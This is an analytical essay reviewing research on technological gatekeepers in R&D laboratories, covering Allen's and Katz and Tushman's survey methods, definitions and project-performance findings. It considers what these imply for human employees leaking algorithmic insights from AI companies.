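# Technological gatekeepers in R&amp;D laboratories and what they imply for leaks from AI labs

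## What a technological gatekeeper is

In the 1960s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began mapping who talked to whom in research and development (R&D) laboratories. In many of these laboratories, most engineers had little useful contact with the technical world outside. The few who had a lot were often the same people colleagues went to with technical questions. The researchers called these people technological gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is a technical employee who ranks high in contact with both colleagues and people outside the organization, and who passes on outside information. The role is informal. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare describe gatekeepers as among the best technical performers in their organization, usually first-level supervisors or below, and easy to find because everyone knows who they are.

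The pattern bears on a newer worry, that algorithmic insights will leak from artificial intelligence (AI) companies. An algorithmic insight is a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, and such insights are part of what puts one company ahead of others. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of them fit into a brief conversation. If a handful of people do most of a lab's talking with outsiders, leaks of this kind might concentrate among them, and the lab could get a lot of protection by paying attention to those few. That wouldn't work if hundreds of researchers share the talking. Research on gatekeepers could help show which is the case, but it has a large limitation. The classic studies measured how information gets into a laboratory, so anything they imply about information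 getting out is an inference.

### From a conversation to a design change

Whelan, Teigland and colleagues divide the gatekeeper's work into three tasks: acquiring outside information, translating it, and passing it on internally (*How Internet technologies impact information flows in R&D; reconsidering the technological gatekeeper*).

An invented example shows how these fit together. Ruth works for a company that makes infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. At a conference she has lunch with a university chemist who studies why rubber swells when it soaks up cleaning fluid. The chemist mentions that a disinfectant now popular in hospitals is especially damaging to one common type of rubber. Ruth has acquired information, but it is not yet useful to anyone at her company, where nobody works on rubber as such.

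But Ruth also talks to a lot of people at work, and she knows that Daniel has spent a month on what the company calls "late drift", in which pumps deliver slightly too little after half a year in service. His team has been treating this as a motor calibration problem. Ruth realizes that a swollen seal would drag on the drive shaft, and that in the company's test data the drag would look like a weak motor. She could send Daniel a paper on solvent uptake in elastomers, but he would probably not read it. Instead she translates it for him, saying that the shaft seal may be thickening with every cleaning and using up the motor's spare force. She tells only Daniel, because he can use the information. He soaks some seals overnight, measures them, and changes the material.

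Several details in this example follow the literature. Whelan and colleagues write that gatekeepers pick out the colleagues who could use a piece of information rather than broadcasting it. They also note that Thomas Allen, the MIT researcher who did most to establish the idea, thought translation might be the gatekeeper's main contribution. Ruth could translate only because she knew both the chemist's finding and Daniel's problem, which she had learned about by talking to people at work. An engineer with her outside contacts but no inside ones could have learned the same fact about rubber at the conference without knowing that it would help Daniel.

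Researchers call this route a two-step flow, in which outside information first reaches a few people, who then pass it to their colleagues. The idea also applies outside laboratories. Katz and Tushman (1979), in *External Communication and Project Performance*, list studies that describe it in school systems, between early and late adopters of an innovation, and between people who produce knowledge and those who use it.

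They also suggest that gatekeepers, less visibly, coach colleagues in dealing with their own outside contacts. Ruth might introduce Daniel to the chemist and tell him what to ask. Daniel would then get the information directly, although the conversation would not have happened without her. So a gatekeeper can strongly influence what information comes into a laboratory even when much of it never passes through them.

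### Why Daniel doesn't just phone the chemist

Ordinary engineers can talk to outsiders directly, so the two-step flow needs an explanation. Ralph Katz and Michael Tushman explained it through what they called communication impedance, the difficulty of exchanging technical information between groups that use different terms, assumptions and ways of framing problems.

People who work together develop a shorthand. To Daniel's team, "late drift" brings to mind a product, a test procedure and a list of explanations already ruled out. This makes talk inside the team fast and fairly safe from misunderstanding, but it makes talk with outsiders harder. An outsider who hears "late drift" learns almost nothing, and Daniel, who thinks he has a motor problem, would never have thought to call a rubber chemist. Katz and Tushman (1980) write in *The Influence of Gatekeepers on Project Performance in a Major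 R&D Facility* that communication gets harder as the mismatch in language and outlook grows.

Before Katz and Tushman ran their own comparison, several studies had found that engineering projects whose members talked more with outsiders tended to do worse. In *An Investigation Into the Managerial Roles and Career Paths of Gatekeepers* (1981), they concluded that most engineers are "simply unable to communicate effectively" with sources outside their organization. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a correlation, because a project already in trouble may look for outside help.

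Impedance should vary with the kind of work. A task is local when one organization's own products and methods define it, and universal when outside specialists would define it the same way. Katz and Tushman's example of universal work is developing new knowledge in glass physics. A glass physicist at another company or in another country would recognize the problem and most of the methods. Making an existing product cheaper or more reliable is local, because it involves many decisions that only insiders know about. In practice, tasks fall along a scale, and Katz and Tushman had laboratory staff place their own projects on it, from basic research through applied research and development to technical service.

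The theory therefore predicts that a project needs someone who can translate when its tasks are local, but that on universal tasks everyone can talk to their outside peers directly, and an intermediary adds little or even gets in the way. Katz and Tushman cite a 1965 study by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who found that scientists with more contacts at other universities were also more productive. If Katz and Tushman are right, there is much less reason for outside contact to concentrate in a few people on universal work.

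### Gatekeepers, spanners, stars and brokers

Haas (2015), in *Crowding at the frontier*, reviewed more than 100 sources and found that researchers often use "boundary spanner", "gatekeeper" and sometimes "knowledge broker" interchangeably. Neal, Neal and Brutzman, in *Research brokers, intermediaries and boundary spanners*, found that articles on health, education and the environment that use such terms usually don't define them.

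"Boundary spanner", the broadest of these terms, covers anyone whose work or contacts link an organization or unit with the outside, whether or not that person is well connected inside. Salespeople and board directors count, though much of their work (finding customers, obtaining resources, representing the firm) has little to do with technical information. Haas treats R&D gatekeepers as a subcategory of boundary spanners who mainly gather information and bring it in. Most researchers define a knowledge broker as someone who does similar work but belongs to neither of the groups they connect, such as a consultant who carries ideas between two client companies.

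The remaining terms come from sociometric surveys, in which people report whom they talked to so that researchers can draw the communication network. Internal stars are the people with the most technical contact with colleagues, usually the top fifth. External stars are the equivalent group for contact with outside people or sources, and gatekeepers are people who belong to both groups.

| Term | Contact with colleagues | Contact with outsiders | Member of the organization? |
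|---|---|---|---|
| Technological gatekeeper | Top group | Top group | Yes |
| Internal star | Top group | Any level | Yes |
| External star | Any level | Top group | Yes |
| Boundary spanner | Any level | Some, through work or personal contacts | Yes |
| Knowledge broker | Connects people from separate groups | Connects people from separate groups | No, belongs to neither group |

Katz and Tushman describe gatekeepers as internal stars who also have a lot of outside contact. Whelan and colleagues use "internal star" only for people who are not in the top fifth for outside contact, so they don't count gatekeepers as internal stars.

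The definition of a gatekeeper changes the results. In a laboratory of 100 engineers, a top-fifth rule always gives 20 internal stars and 20 external stars. Anywhere from zero to 20 engineers could be both, and if the two kinds of contact were unrelated, about four would be (a fifth of a fifth). A researcher who calls every external star a gatekeeper will report 20, while one who requires a gatekeeper to be both kinds of star may report four from the same data. Finding a few gatekeepers in a laboratory is also weak evidence of a special role, since a few would turn up by chance.

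Contact surveys also don't fully measure what the definition describes. According to Haas, Allen and his colleagues wanted their term to separate people who transfer information from people who have plenty of outside contact but transfer nothing. A contact survey shows only who talks to whom. It gives little information about what they say, as Haas also points out, and it can't show whether anyone translated anything. Strictly, a survey identifies people who are well placed to be gatekeepers.

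Outside R&D, "gatekeeper" often means a person who decides what gets through and can withhold it, which is nearly the opposite of the R&D meaning. The psychologist Kurt Lewin introduced the term in this sense in 1947, in work on how households decide what food to prepare. Later writers applied it to newspaper editors, hospital staff who sort incoming patients, and family doctors who control access to specialists. Haas counted 3,495 publications between 1965 and 2014 that mention gatekeepers, and many of them are not about the R&D kind. The everyday meaning is especially misleading in a discussion of leaks, because it suggests someone who blocks the flow of information.

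### Where the idea came from

Allen was a Boeing engineer when he enrolled at MIT. A friendship with the management professor Donald Marquis drew him toward studying how organizations manage engineers, according to Husband's *Thomas J. Allen, Beloved Sloanie Professor, Dies at 89*. Allen finished his doctorate and joined the faculty in 1966.

Allen's early research, funded by NASA and then the National Science Foundation, studied cases in which government agencies had contracted two or three laboratories to work on the same problem. He could trace where each laboratory's ideas had come from and compare the results. *The Differential Performance of Information Channels in the Transfer of Technology* (Allen, 1966) reported on 19 such projects, most of them concerned with spacecraft and related equipment. Engineers adopted 41 of the 132 ideas they got from the customer (31%) and 24 of the 44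 they got from technical colleagues elsewhere in their own laboratory (55%), which suggests that they judged their colleagues' ideas to be better on average.

Allen and Cohen reported in 1969 that the people who supplied their colleagues with information either used more outside contacts or read more than the rest of the staff. Their article was the journal version of a 1968 working paper, *Information flow in R & D laboratories* (Allen and Cohen, 1968). By 1968 the MIT group had been studying such questions for about five years, according to *Organizational Aspects of Information Flow in Technology* (Allen, 1968).

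Allen gathered a decade of this research into a 1977 book, *Managing the Flow of Technology*. The same year, Tushman published an article on boundary roles in R&D, which Haas credits with introducing the phrase "boundary spanner". Tushman, at Columbia, then joined Katz, at MIT, to study whether gatekeepers help projects. They noted that plenty of research showed that gatekeepers existed, but that there was "virtually no direct evidence" that gatekeepers improved performance.

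### Information in and information out

All of this work is about information coming in. Allen's engineers reported ideas they had received. Katz and Tushman had laboratory staff write down whom they had talked to about work and how often, then compared those counts with how well projects did. The counts don't show which way information moved, since a conversation in which an engineer learned something counts the same as one in which the engineer gave something away. Katz and Tushman treated the counts as a measure of incoming information because that was what they were studying.

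Outward flow is technical information that leaves an organization through its people, with or without permission. Some theorists assign it to a different role. Waring (2019) summarizes a typology by the sociologists Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez in which "gatekeepers" handle exchanges coming into a group and "representatives" handle exchanges going out. One person can be both. Ruth may have only listened to the chemist. But to get the chemist talking, she may well have said that her company's pumps were drifting and that nobody knew why, which a competitor would have liked to know.

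We can't tell which it was by counting Ruth's lunches. Her outside contacts give her the opportunity to disclose things, and her inside contacts give her more to disclose, since she knows about Daniel's work as well as her own. An external star who rarely talks to colleagues has the same opportunity but less to disclose. Daniel has hardly any outside contacts, but he could still do more damage than either of them in one conversation with a friend at a rival firm if he happens to know the thing that matters.

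## Communication surveys and how gatekeepers are identified

Research on public opinion had already described a two-step flow of information. An early working paper, *Information Flow in an R&D Laboratory*, suggested that the same flow might occur in laboratories without anyone planning it, through certain "key individuals". To test this, researchers first had to identify those people.

Allen and Cohen used a version of the sociometric survey in two laboratories to map who discussed technical matters with whom. They concluded that both social ties and the structure of the work had shaped the networks. The people who supplied their colleagues with information either used more outside contacts or read more than everyone else.

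The "or" matters for leaks because reading brings information in without telling outsiders anything. Allen and Cohen had good reason to look at both reading and conversation, since an engineer who learns about a new alloy from a journal can help colleagues as much as one who hears about it over lunch. But some of the most consulted people in these two laboratories may have learned mainly by reading, which gave them no special opportunity to leak anything. Any study that counts reading as outside contact could exaggerate how often the best-informed insiders are also the people who talk most to outsiders.

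Allen later extended the comparison to more laboratories and looked at reading and talking separately. Course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare show his results for "high communicators", the people with the most technical contact inside each laboratory. He compared them with their colleagues on reading of refereed journals in ten laboratories and on regular informal contacts outside the organization in seven. Six laboratories appear in both comparisons. The table counts laboratories by the significance level of the gap. A level of 0.05 means that luck would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20 if the two groups were alike.

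| Comparison | Laboratories | Below 0.001 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.02 | Below 0.05 | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal reading | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Outside contacts | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

This result is consistent and unlikely to be due to chance. Allen's comparisons are good evidence that people who talk a lot inside the laboratory also tend to talk more with outsiders. But they don't show how much of the laboratory's outside contact goes through those people, which matters more for leaks. Suppose a laboratory has 20 high communicators with four outside contacts each, and 80 other engineers with two each. The high communicators have twice as many contacts per person, but only 80 of the laboratory's 240.

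### Fifteen weeks in one laboratory

Katz, Tushman, Allen and Lee all used data from one large survey of a large American corporation's R&D facility, and their papers show how researchers use conversations to identify gatekeepers. *Organizational Integration of New Technical Staff as a Function of the Nature* (Lee and Allen, 1981) describes the laboratory as a leading developer of a fairly mature technology in a specialized branch of the chemical industry. The laboratory was separate from the rest of the company and employed 735 people. The researchers surveyed only the 345 professionals, who worked in seven departments and were each assigned to just one of 61 projects.

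The researchers picked one random day a week for 15 weeks, with each weekday used equally often. At the end of that day, every professional received a list of the entire technical staff and ticked the names of people with whom they had discussed a scientific or technical subject. The professionals reported outside conversations in a similar way. Katz and Tushman also told people to record how many times they had talked to each contact and to leave out purely social conversations and anything in writing.

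A quicker method is to ask people once about their habits. In 2008, Whelan and colleagues surveyed a medical device company, asking staff which colleagues they discussed technical issues with at least once a week. This takes minutes instead of months. However, most people can remember fairly well whom they talked to today, and a question about habits requires them to generalize from memory. Whelan and colleagues also call the once-a-week threshold "purely arbitrary".

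Katz and Tushman report an overall response rate of 93%. Lee and Allen put it at about 90% after allowing for absences, and say the average person returned ten forms. So even with very good cooperation, a typical engineer returned no form for about a third of the sampled days. Lee and Allen adjusted for this by converting each person's total into a weekly average.

Both people in a conversation inside the laboratory had a chance to report it, and for 68% of the reported internal contacts, both did. Some of the remaining 32% may be exaggerated, but one person may also have forgotten a conversation that solved the other's problem, or the two may have disagreed about whether a chat by the coffee machine was technical.

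Katz and Tushman then sorted the contacts by where the other person worked, from the same project out to the wider corporation and beyond. They counted two categories as outside the organization: professional contacts, at universities, consulting firms and professional societies, and operational contacts, at suppliers, vendors and customers. Because they added the two together, an engineer who talks a lot with a valve supplier can score as high as one who talks a lot with professors. This seems reasonable for studying leaks, since a supplier may also work for competitors.

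Finally, they applied the top-fifth rule to both kinds of contact, ranking inside contact within each department. They found gatekeepers on 20 projects and none on another 40.

### What the forms miss

Katz and Tushman could not survey every supplier and professor their engineers might have called, so they relied on the engineers' own reports of outside contacts. If people reported outside conversations about as reliably as inside ones, the other party would have failed to confirm roughly one in three. The true figure could be higher or lower. A printed list of names helps people remember conversations with colleagues, but no list could cover everyone outside.

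Self-report is also better suited to studying information that enters a lab than information that leaves it. An engineer has little reason to hide a call to a professor who helped with a problem, but someone who told a friend at a rival company too much has a reason to leave the conversation off the form, or may never have thought of it as technical. The survey would then be least reliable on the contacts that matter most for leaks.

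Lee and Allen list travel among the reasons for missing forms, and many engineers see the most outsiders when they travel. In the earlier example, Ruth met the rubber chemist at a conference. She probably would not have been at her desk that evening to fill in a form, and a weekly average based on her days in the office would treat the conference as an ordinary day. So the survey may undercount outside contact most for the people who have the most of it.

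The outside counts were also small. Among professionals with at least two years at the laboratory, Lee and Allen found an average of about 37 technical conversations a week, 2.2 of them with people outside the firm. Assuming a five-day week, ten forms would have recorded four or five outside conversations for an average person. A single week of frequent conversations with a vendor could therefore move someone into the top fifth. The internal ranking is steadier because it uses many more conversations.

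The survey missed most rare conversations. It covered 75 working days over fifteen weeks, and a typical person reported on ten of them, so a one-off conversation had about a 13% chance of being recorded. This has little effect on identifying who keeps a laboratory up to date, since keeping up takes regular contact. But it is a serious limitation for studying how algorithmic insights spread, if some of them can be explained in one brief conversation.

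The form did record a little about content, with separate columns for defining or evaluating a problem, generating ideas, locating information, and administrative matters. Lee and Allen combined the first three into a single count of technical communication. Even taken separately, the columns show only the purpose of a conversation, so a remark about the weather's effect on a test rig would go in the same column as the solution to a problem the whole industry was working on.

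Surveys that count conversations miss the information that moves between organizations through hiring. Lee and Allen thought researchers had neglected hiring as a way of acquiring technology, and asked what better way there could be to get information than to hire the people who have it. They pointed out that an engineer who changes jobs brings along much that the previous employer might consider proprietary. That information leaves the previous employer even if the engineer never talked to an outsider before changing jobs.

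### How the rules change the list

Katz and Tushman acknowledge that researchers have used slightly different criteria to identify gatekeepers. An invented example shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose a survey of the ten engineers at Ruth's company produces these totals over ten days, where "confirmed" means that both people reported the conversation.

| Engineer | Conversations with colleagues | Of these, confirmed | Conversations with outsiders | Articles read |
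|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 33 | 24 | 2 | 14 |
| Ruth | 30 | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| Elena | 28 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Daniel | 24 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Marcus | 21 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Hannah | 19 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Wei | 17 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Lucy | 15 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tom | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Priya | 9 | 7 | 11 | 1 |

The top fifth of ten people is two. Omar and Ruth talk to colleagues most, and Priya and Ruth talk to outsiders most. Ruth is the only person in the top two for both, so she is the gatekeeper.

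If the cut-off moves from the top two to the top three, Elena, who ranks third on both counts, becomes a second gatekeeper. She was only two conversations behind Ruth on each count, and her work has not changed. The looser rule doubles the number of gatekeepers, so the number reported depends on the rule as much as on the laboratory.

Suppose instead the researcher keeps the top-fifth rule but counts only confirmed conversations, as Whelan and colleagues did to keep overreporting from distorting their results. Ruth drops to fourth for inside contact, behind Omar, Elena and Daniel. Neither Omar nor Elena is in the top two for outside contact, so the laboratory has no gatekeeper. Ruth might have been exaggerating, but the stricter rule can also exclude good gatekeepers, who may make a useful remark in passing that the recipient doesn't remember as a conversation.

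Counting reading changes the answer again. Whelan and colleagues asked about academic publications and internet sources as well as personal contacts. Adding the articles each person read to their outside conversations raises Omar's total to 16, ahead of Priya's 12 and Ruth's 11, and makes him the only gatekeeper. He may well be the person who keeps the company up to date, but he talked to an outsider only twice in ten days. A company that used this list to decide whom to warn about careless talk would warn Omar and skip Ruth.

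Priya isn't a gatekeeper under any of these rules, although she talks to outsiders more than anyone else does. Excluding her makes sense for the rules' original purpose, because information she doesn't pass on doesn't help her colleagues. But it is a serious gap for studying leaks, because she could still tell outsiders about her own project.

The example exaggerates the problem, because each person in a group of ten is a tenth of the staff. In a laboratory of 345, people far above the cutoff on both counts would remain gatekeepers under most reasonable rules, and changing the rule would mainly affect people near the cutoff. Still, a laboratory that wants to protect itself would do better to examine the two counts separately than to rely on a list of gatekeepers.

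### The people the surveys identified

The MIT slides also describe gatekeepers as approachable and rare on the technical ladder, a promotion track that some companies offer to specialists who don't want to manage people. Engineers with a problem tend to take it to someone competent, so gatekeepers' high technical performance may help them gain many inside contacts, as well as result from having them.

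Katz and Tushman report that earlier research usually found that between 50% and 80% of gatekeepers were first-level supervisors. In the laboratory they studied, project supervisors made up 80% of the gatekeepers on research projects, 75% on development projects and 71% on technical service projects. If each project had one supervisor, supervisors were only about a sixth of the professional staff, so they were heavily overrepresented among gatekeepers. This may be partly because a supervisor's job involves talking to the team, other departments and vendors.

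Yet a list of supervisors would be a poor substitute for a survey. On development and technical service projects, 11 supervisors were gatekeepers and at least 31 were not. A company that watched all the supervisors would mostly be watching people who were not gatekeepers, and it would miss the gatekeepers who supervised nobody.

Colleagues might be better at identifying gatekeepers. If everyone in a laboratory knows who its gatekeepers are, as the slides claim, a manager could just ask. This should work well for the half of the definition that concerns help inside the laboratory, because engineers can see whom their colleagues go to for it. They see much less of whom their colleagues talk to outside. They would probably name Omar as quickly as Ruth, and might not name Priya at all.

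Whelan and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, write that few gatekeepers have been in the organization for less than five years, because it takes time to learn who is working on what. Lee and Allen compared the outside contact of 68 professionals who had joined within the past two years with that of 175 who had been there longer. Both groups averaged 2.2 outside conversations a week, but the newcomers varied more, and some had very many. The newcomers also published more, at 0.43 papers a year against 0.16.

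Newcomers had fewer conversations outside their own department than longer-serving colleagues did. In development work, they had fewer than a third as many. Lee and Allen found no significant difference in conversations within departments. So a well-connected new hire could probably tell an outsider little about the rest of the laboratory, but might know their own department's work about as well as anyone there.

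Katz and Tushman warn against assuming, as many earlier studies of boundary spanners did, that people with a lot of outside contact are also well connected inside their organization. They cite evidence suggesting that people with only outside contacts are often isolated from their colleagues and often perform poorly.

There may be no single type of boundary spanner to look for. *Characteristics and External Orientations of Boundary Spanning Individuals* (Tushman and Scanlan, 1981) found that boundary spanners' traits depended on the work their unit did and on which boundary they spanned. For instance, the person who links a laboratory to universities needn't resemble the one who links it to the company's marketing staff. But the paper also found substantial overlap, with many of the same people spanning more than one boundary, so someone who carries information between parts of a company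 may also link it to the outside.

Firms seem to have gatekeepers whether or not their technology is changing quickly. Researchers had found gatekeepers in firms whose technology was changing rapidly, and data from six firms in three industries later showed them in slower-changing businesses too. Many of the gatekeeper traits from the earlier surveys also appeared in these firms.

*International technological gatekeeper* (Allen, Piepmeier and Cooney, 1971) describes people who act as intermediaries in passing technology between countries. According to the MIT slides, these gatekeepers tended to be engineers and scientists who had worked abroad and come home, so they had contacts in both places. Visitors from other countries had very high foreign contact but too little domestic contact to qualify as gatekeepers.

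## Comparisons of projects with and without gatekeepers

If gatekeepers are as valuable as Allen thought, projects that have one should do better than projects that don't. To test this, Katz and Tushman compared 20 projects with gatekeepers to 40 without, in the laboratory where they ran the fifteen-week survey. Nine senior managers each rated the projects they knew well enough to judge, on a seven-point scale from very low to very high. They could consider anything they thought relevant, including schedule, budget, innovativeness, adaptability, and cooperation with the rest of the company. On average 4.7 managers rated each project, and they agreed with each other fairly well.

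Projects with gatekeepers had an average rating of 4.70, and projects without them averaged 4.53. *The Relation of Internal Communication and R&D Project Performance* (Allen, Lee and Tushman, 1977) used the same ratings and reported project scores from 3.0 to 6.4. The difference of 0.17 is small compared with that range and could easily be due to chance.

But this average combines large differences in opposite directions. Correlations run from −1 to +1. In the table, a positive correlation means projects with a gatekeeper tended to get higher ratings than those without, and a negative one means the opposite.

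| Kind of work | Projects with a gatekeeper | Projects without | Correlation between having a gatekeeper and the project's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 | 9 | −.47 |
| Development | 8 | 15 | +.51 |
| Technical service | 7 | 16 | Near zero |

If ratings varied about as much within each kind of work as across the whole laboratory, the correlations for research projects and for development projects each correspond to a gap of roughly three-quarters of a point between projects with and without gatekeepers. The five research projects with gatekeepers averaged only 4.22. Katz and Tushman also tested whether the link between gatekeepers and ratings depended on the kind of work, and a result as strong as theirs would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

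### Why research differed from development

Katz and Tushman explain the contrast through communication impedance, which is high in local work such as development and low in universal work such as research. This explains why a research project wouldn't need a gatekeeper, but not why research projects that had one did worse. Katz and Tushman suggest that gatekeepers might get in the way of their colleagues' own outside contacts, though they had only five such projects. Data from Allen and colleagues on how evenly project members shared the talking within their team suggest another possibility. Research projects did worse when one or a few people dominated (a correlation of −.50), while development projects showed almost no correlation (−.01). The average project had only 5.3 members, and a gatekeeper is by definition one of the biggest talkers in the department. So the research projects with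 gatekeepers may have done worse because one person dominated a small team's discussions, rather than because of any effect on outside contacts.

Katz and Tushman (1979), in *Communication Patterns, Project Performance and Task Characteristics*, looked at how unevenly outside contact was spread among each project's members, a measure closer to what matters for leaks. Research projects did better when members shared contact with outside professionals fairly evenly, while technical service projects did better when a few members had most of it. Development projects also did better when a few members handled most of the contact with outside consultants, although that link was weaker. The spread of contact with customers and suppliers had no clear link to performance in any kind of project.

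However, development projects did better when members evenly shared contact with other parts of the company, such as marketing and manufacturing. This fits the theory reasonably well, because people in the same company have more language in common and less need for a translator.

None of this shows that research projects share their outside contacts evenly. Gatekeepers were about as common on research projects (5 of 14) as on development projects (8 of 23) and technical service projects (7 of 23). A few researchers may still handle much of a laboratory's contact with outsiders, even if the laboratory would do better with more people involved.

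### Whether gatekeepers help colleagues talk to outsiders

Katz and Tushman also found a way to check whether gatekeepers coach their colleagues. If gatekeepers only bring in information, their colleagues' own outside contacts should be no more useful than those of engineers on projects without gatekeepers.

They therefore left out the gatekeeper's contacts and correlated the project's rating with the rest of its outside contact. On projects without a gatekeeper, they left out the supervisor's contacts instead.

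| Kind of work | Correlation where the project had a gatekeeper | Correlation where it had none |
|---|---|---|
| Research | +.37 | +.70 |
| Development | +.55 | −.21 |
| Technical service | +.64 | −.03 |

In development and technical service projects, outside contact by ordinary members was associated with better performance only if the project had a gatekeeper. These figures exclude the gatekeepers' own conversations, so those conversations can't explain the result. Katz and Tushman conclude that gatekeepers also train and coach their colleagues in dealing with outsiders. In research projects, members' outside contact was associated with better performance with or without a gatekeeper, as we would expect if researchers need no help dealing with outsiders.

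Projects did better with more contact between their supervisor and outsiders only when the supervisor was a gatekeeper. When the supervisor was not a gatekeeper, more outside contact went with worse performance, with correlations of −.51 for development projects and −.34 for technical service. For supervisors who were gatekeepers, the correlations were +.37 and +.77, respectively. Supervisors without a gatekeeper's contacts seem to have had the same trouble with outsiders as everyone else.

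The finding is about how useful these outside conversations were and gives little information about how many there were. Katz and Tushman report no significant differences in average communication between the groups they compared, but with only seven or eight gatekeeper projects of each kind, they could have missed a fairly large difference. Still, if they are right about coaching, a gatekeeper's colleagues also have useful conversations with outsiders, and a company that watched only the gatekeeper would miss those.

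### The puzzle of technical service

Technical service projects are even more local than development projects, so Katz and Tushman expected gatekeepers to help them too. But projects with gatekeepers were rated no higher than those without, even though engineers apparently got little from outsiders unless their project had a gatekeeper.

Katz and Tushman suggest that technical service projects got outside information from senior managers instead of gatekeepers. Technical service work mostly uses mature technology, so senior managers can follow outside developments well enough and pass the news down through formal channels. Development involves newer knowledge that only people close to the work can follow, so it needs a gatekeeper on the project. Katz and Tushman cite a 1979 article by Allen, Tushman and Lee, *Technology Transfer as a Function of Position on Research, Development, and Technical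 Service Continuum*, in support.

This explanation is plausible, but Katz and Tushman proposed it after their prediction about technical service had failed, and another of their results counts against it. They had asked staff how fast the techniques, skills and information their project needed were changing. If stable technology makes gatekeepers unnecessary, gatekeepers should have mattered less on development projects where little was changing. But development projects with gatekeepers got better ratings whether their work was changing quickly or slowly.

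### How far to trust the results

All these figures come from one laboratory working on a fairly mature technology. Several papers report them, but they share the same survey and ratings, so they amount to one study. The article by Allen, Tushman and Lee adds little independent support. Katz and Tushman say it offers only inferential evidence that gatekeepers improve performance, which is why they ran a direct comparison.

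Katz and Tushman also predicted that projects with gatekeepers would perform better in development and worse in research. The prediction was correct, but it makes the result less convincing than a correct prediction normally would, because they had a good idea of what they would find. The paper is from July 1979, and in January of that year they had already reported a similar contrast in the same data, for projects where a few people had most of the outside contact.

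The ratings are managers' opinions and can be unfair. Allen and colleagues discarded a tenth manager's scores because they were biased. Managers may also think well of a project because they know its gatekeeper, who talks to a lot of people and is usually the project's supervisor. This could explain the high ratings of development projects with gatekeepers, but not the low ratings of research projects with gatekeepers, since knowing the gatekeeper should have helped those just as much.

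The small number of projects is a bigger worry. The significance levels that Katz and Tushman report match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. On a two-sided test, a correlation as strong as the one for research would arise by chance about 9% of the time, which misses the usual 5% standard. With 14 projects, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.80 to slightly above zero. The development result is firmer, since it would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. It seems reasonable to believe that gatekeepers were associated with better development projects in this laboratory, and possible that they harmed research.

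The evidence on colleagues' contacts is weaker than the size of the correlations suggests. On a two-sided test, chance would produce a gap as wide as the one in development about 12% of the time, and a gap as wide as the one in technical service about 17% of the time. The two gaps are more persuasive together because they are in the same direction, and chance would produce a combined result this strong about 4% of the time.

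Even if the correlations are real, a project's performance may have produced its gatekeeper. A successful development project might attract visits from vendors, invitations to conferences and requests for advice from nearby projects, and one of its members could become a gatekeeper as a result. A research project in trouble might rely heavily on the one member who knows people elsewhere. Katz and Tushman acknowledge that they can't tell whether communication improves performance or performance increases communication, and they think it is probably both.

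Katz and Tushman found that every gatekeeper had been in their project group for about two years or more, so managers had not recently moved them onto projects that were already succeeding. But these projects were lasting areas of work, each with its own supervisor, and one could have been succeeding for much longer than two years, before its gatekeeper joined. Katz and Tushman also compared the age, education and tenure of people on projects with and without gatekeepers and found no significant differences. Project size could also matter, because a project with 15 members is more likely to include a gatekeeper than a project with two. But it would be hard to explain the opposite results in research and development by size unless size helped one kind of project and hurt the other.

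The idea that success attracts gatekeepers also can't explain the whole pattern by itself. If it were true everywhere, gatekeepers should also have turned up on the better research projects. Reverse causation could still explain the pattern if success produces gatekeepers in development and trouble produces them in research, but that requires two explanations where Katz and Tushman need one.

Reverse causation is more of a threat to the finding about colleagues. Suppose Daniel's team has nobody like Ruth and calls the seal supplier only when pumps start failing. On projects like that, frequent outside contact is a sign of trouble, so it will be correlated with low ratings even if every call helps. On a project with a gatekeeper, people may talk to outsiders routinely, so their calls don't indicate that anything is wrong. This would remove a negative correlation even if the gatekeeper coached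 nobody. It wouldn't by itself produce correlations as high as .55 and .64, but successful projects may also have more time for outside conversations, or more outsiders who want to talk to them.

### Later studies

Most later research tested related claims rather than repeating the comparison. *The Relation Between Research and Development Project Performance and Technical Communication* covers 49 government-funded projects in Afghanistan in 1979. Among projects with middling or high performance, those that communicated more often did better. Among the weakest projects, those more central in the communication network did worse. This adds to the evidence that more contact isn't always better, but it concerns the position of whole projects, not of individuals within them.

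Much of the research on teams also uses "external" to mean outside the team. Ancona and Caldwell (1992), in *Bridging the Boundary*, surveyed members of 45 new-product teams about how they dealt with people outside the team, including people higher up in their own organizations. A team can have plenty of external contact in this sense without sharing any information outside the company.

*A Contingency Framework for the Performance Consequences of Team Boundary Management* (Leicht-Deobald, Backmann and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 85 studies covering 10,848 teams. Teams that did more to manage their relations with outsiders tended to perform better, and the benefit was larger when those outsiders belonged to other organizations. This weakens the general claim that most teams gain nothing from contact outside their organization. But the analysis also counts coordination, lobbying and protecting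 the team from interruptions, so it only loosely tests a claim about technical conversations. It also includes many kinds of team besides R&D projects, and some of the individual studies found no benefit or a negative effect.

Leicht-Deobald and colleagues found that these activities were more beneficial when formal team leaders carried them out than when other members did. This may not be a reason to leave outside contact to a few people, because their results tentatively suggest that the leaders' advantage came from shielding the team rather than from connecting it with outsiders. Formal leaders are also not the same as gatekeepers, as the supervisors in Katz and Tushman's laboratory showed.

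The closest later test of whether gatekeepers help their colleagues is *Impact of qualified gatekeepers on team absorptive capacity*, by Yu, Washida and Sasaki. They surveyed 32 R&D teams in two Japanese manufacturing laboratories and identified gatekeepers from the communication network, without relying on managers to name them. Gatekeepers had no direct effect on how well their teams acquired and understood outside knowledge, but they did have a direct effect on how well their teams adapted and used it. They also helped indirectly, by making it easier for colleagues to combine what they knew and to coordinate with other teams.

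This agrees with Katz and Tushman that a gatekeeper does more than bring in outside information, but Yu and colleagues mostly describe help with knowledge inside the company. In the pump example, Ruth would help Daniel more by knowing which other team had already tested the seals than by teaching him how to talk to chemists.

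## Studies over time and attempts to appoint gatekeepers

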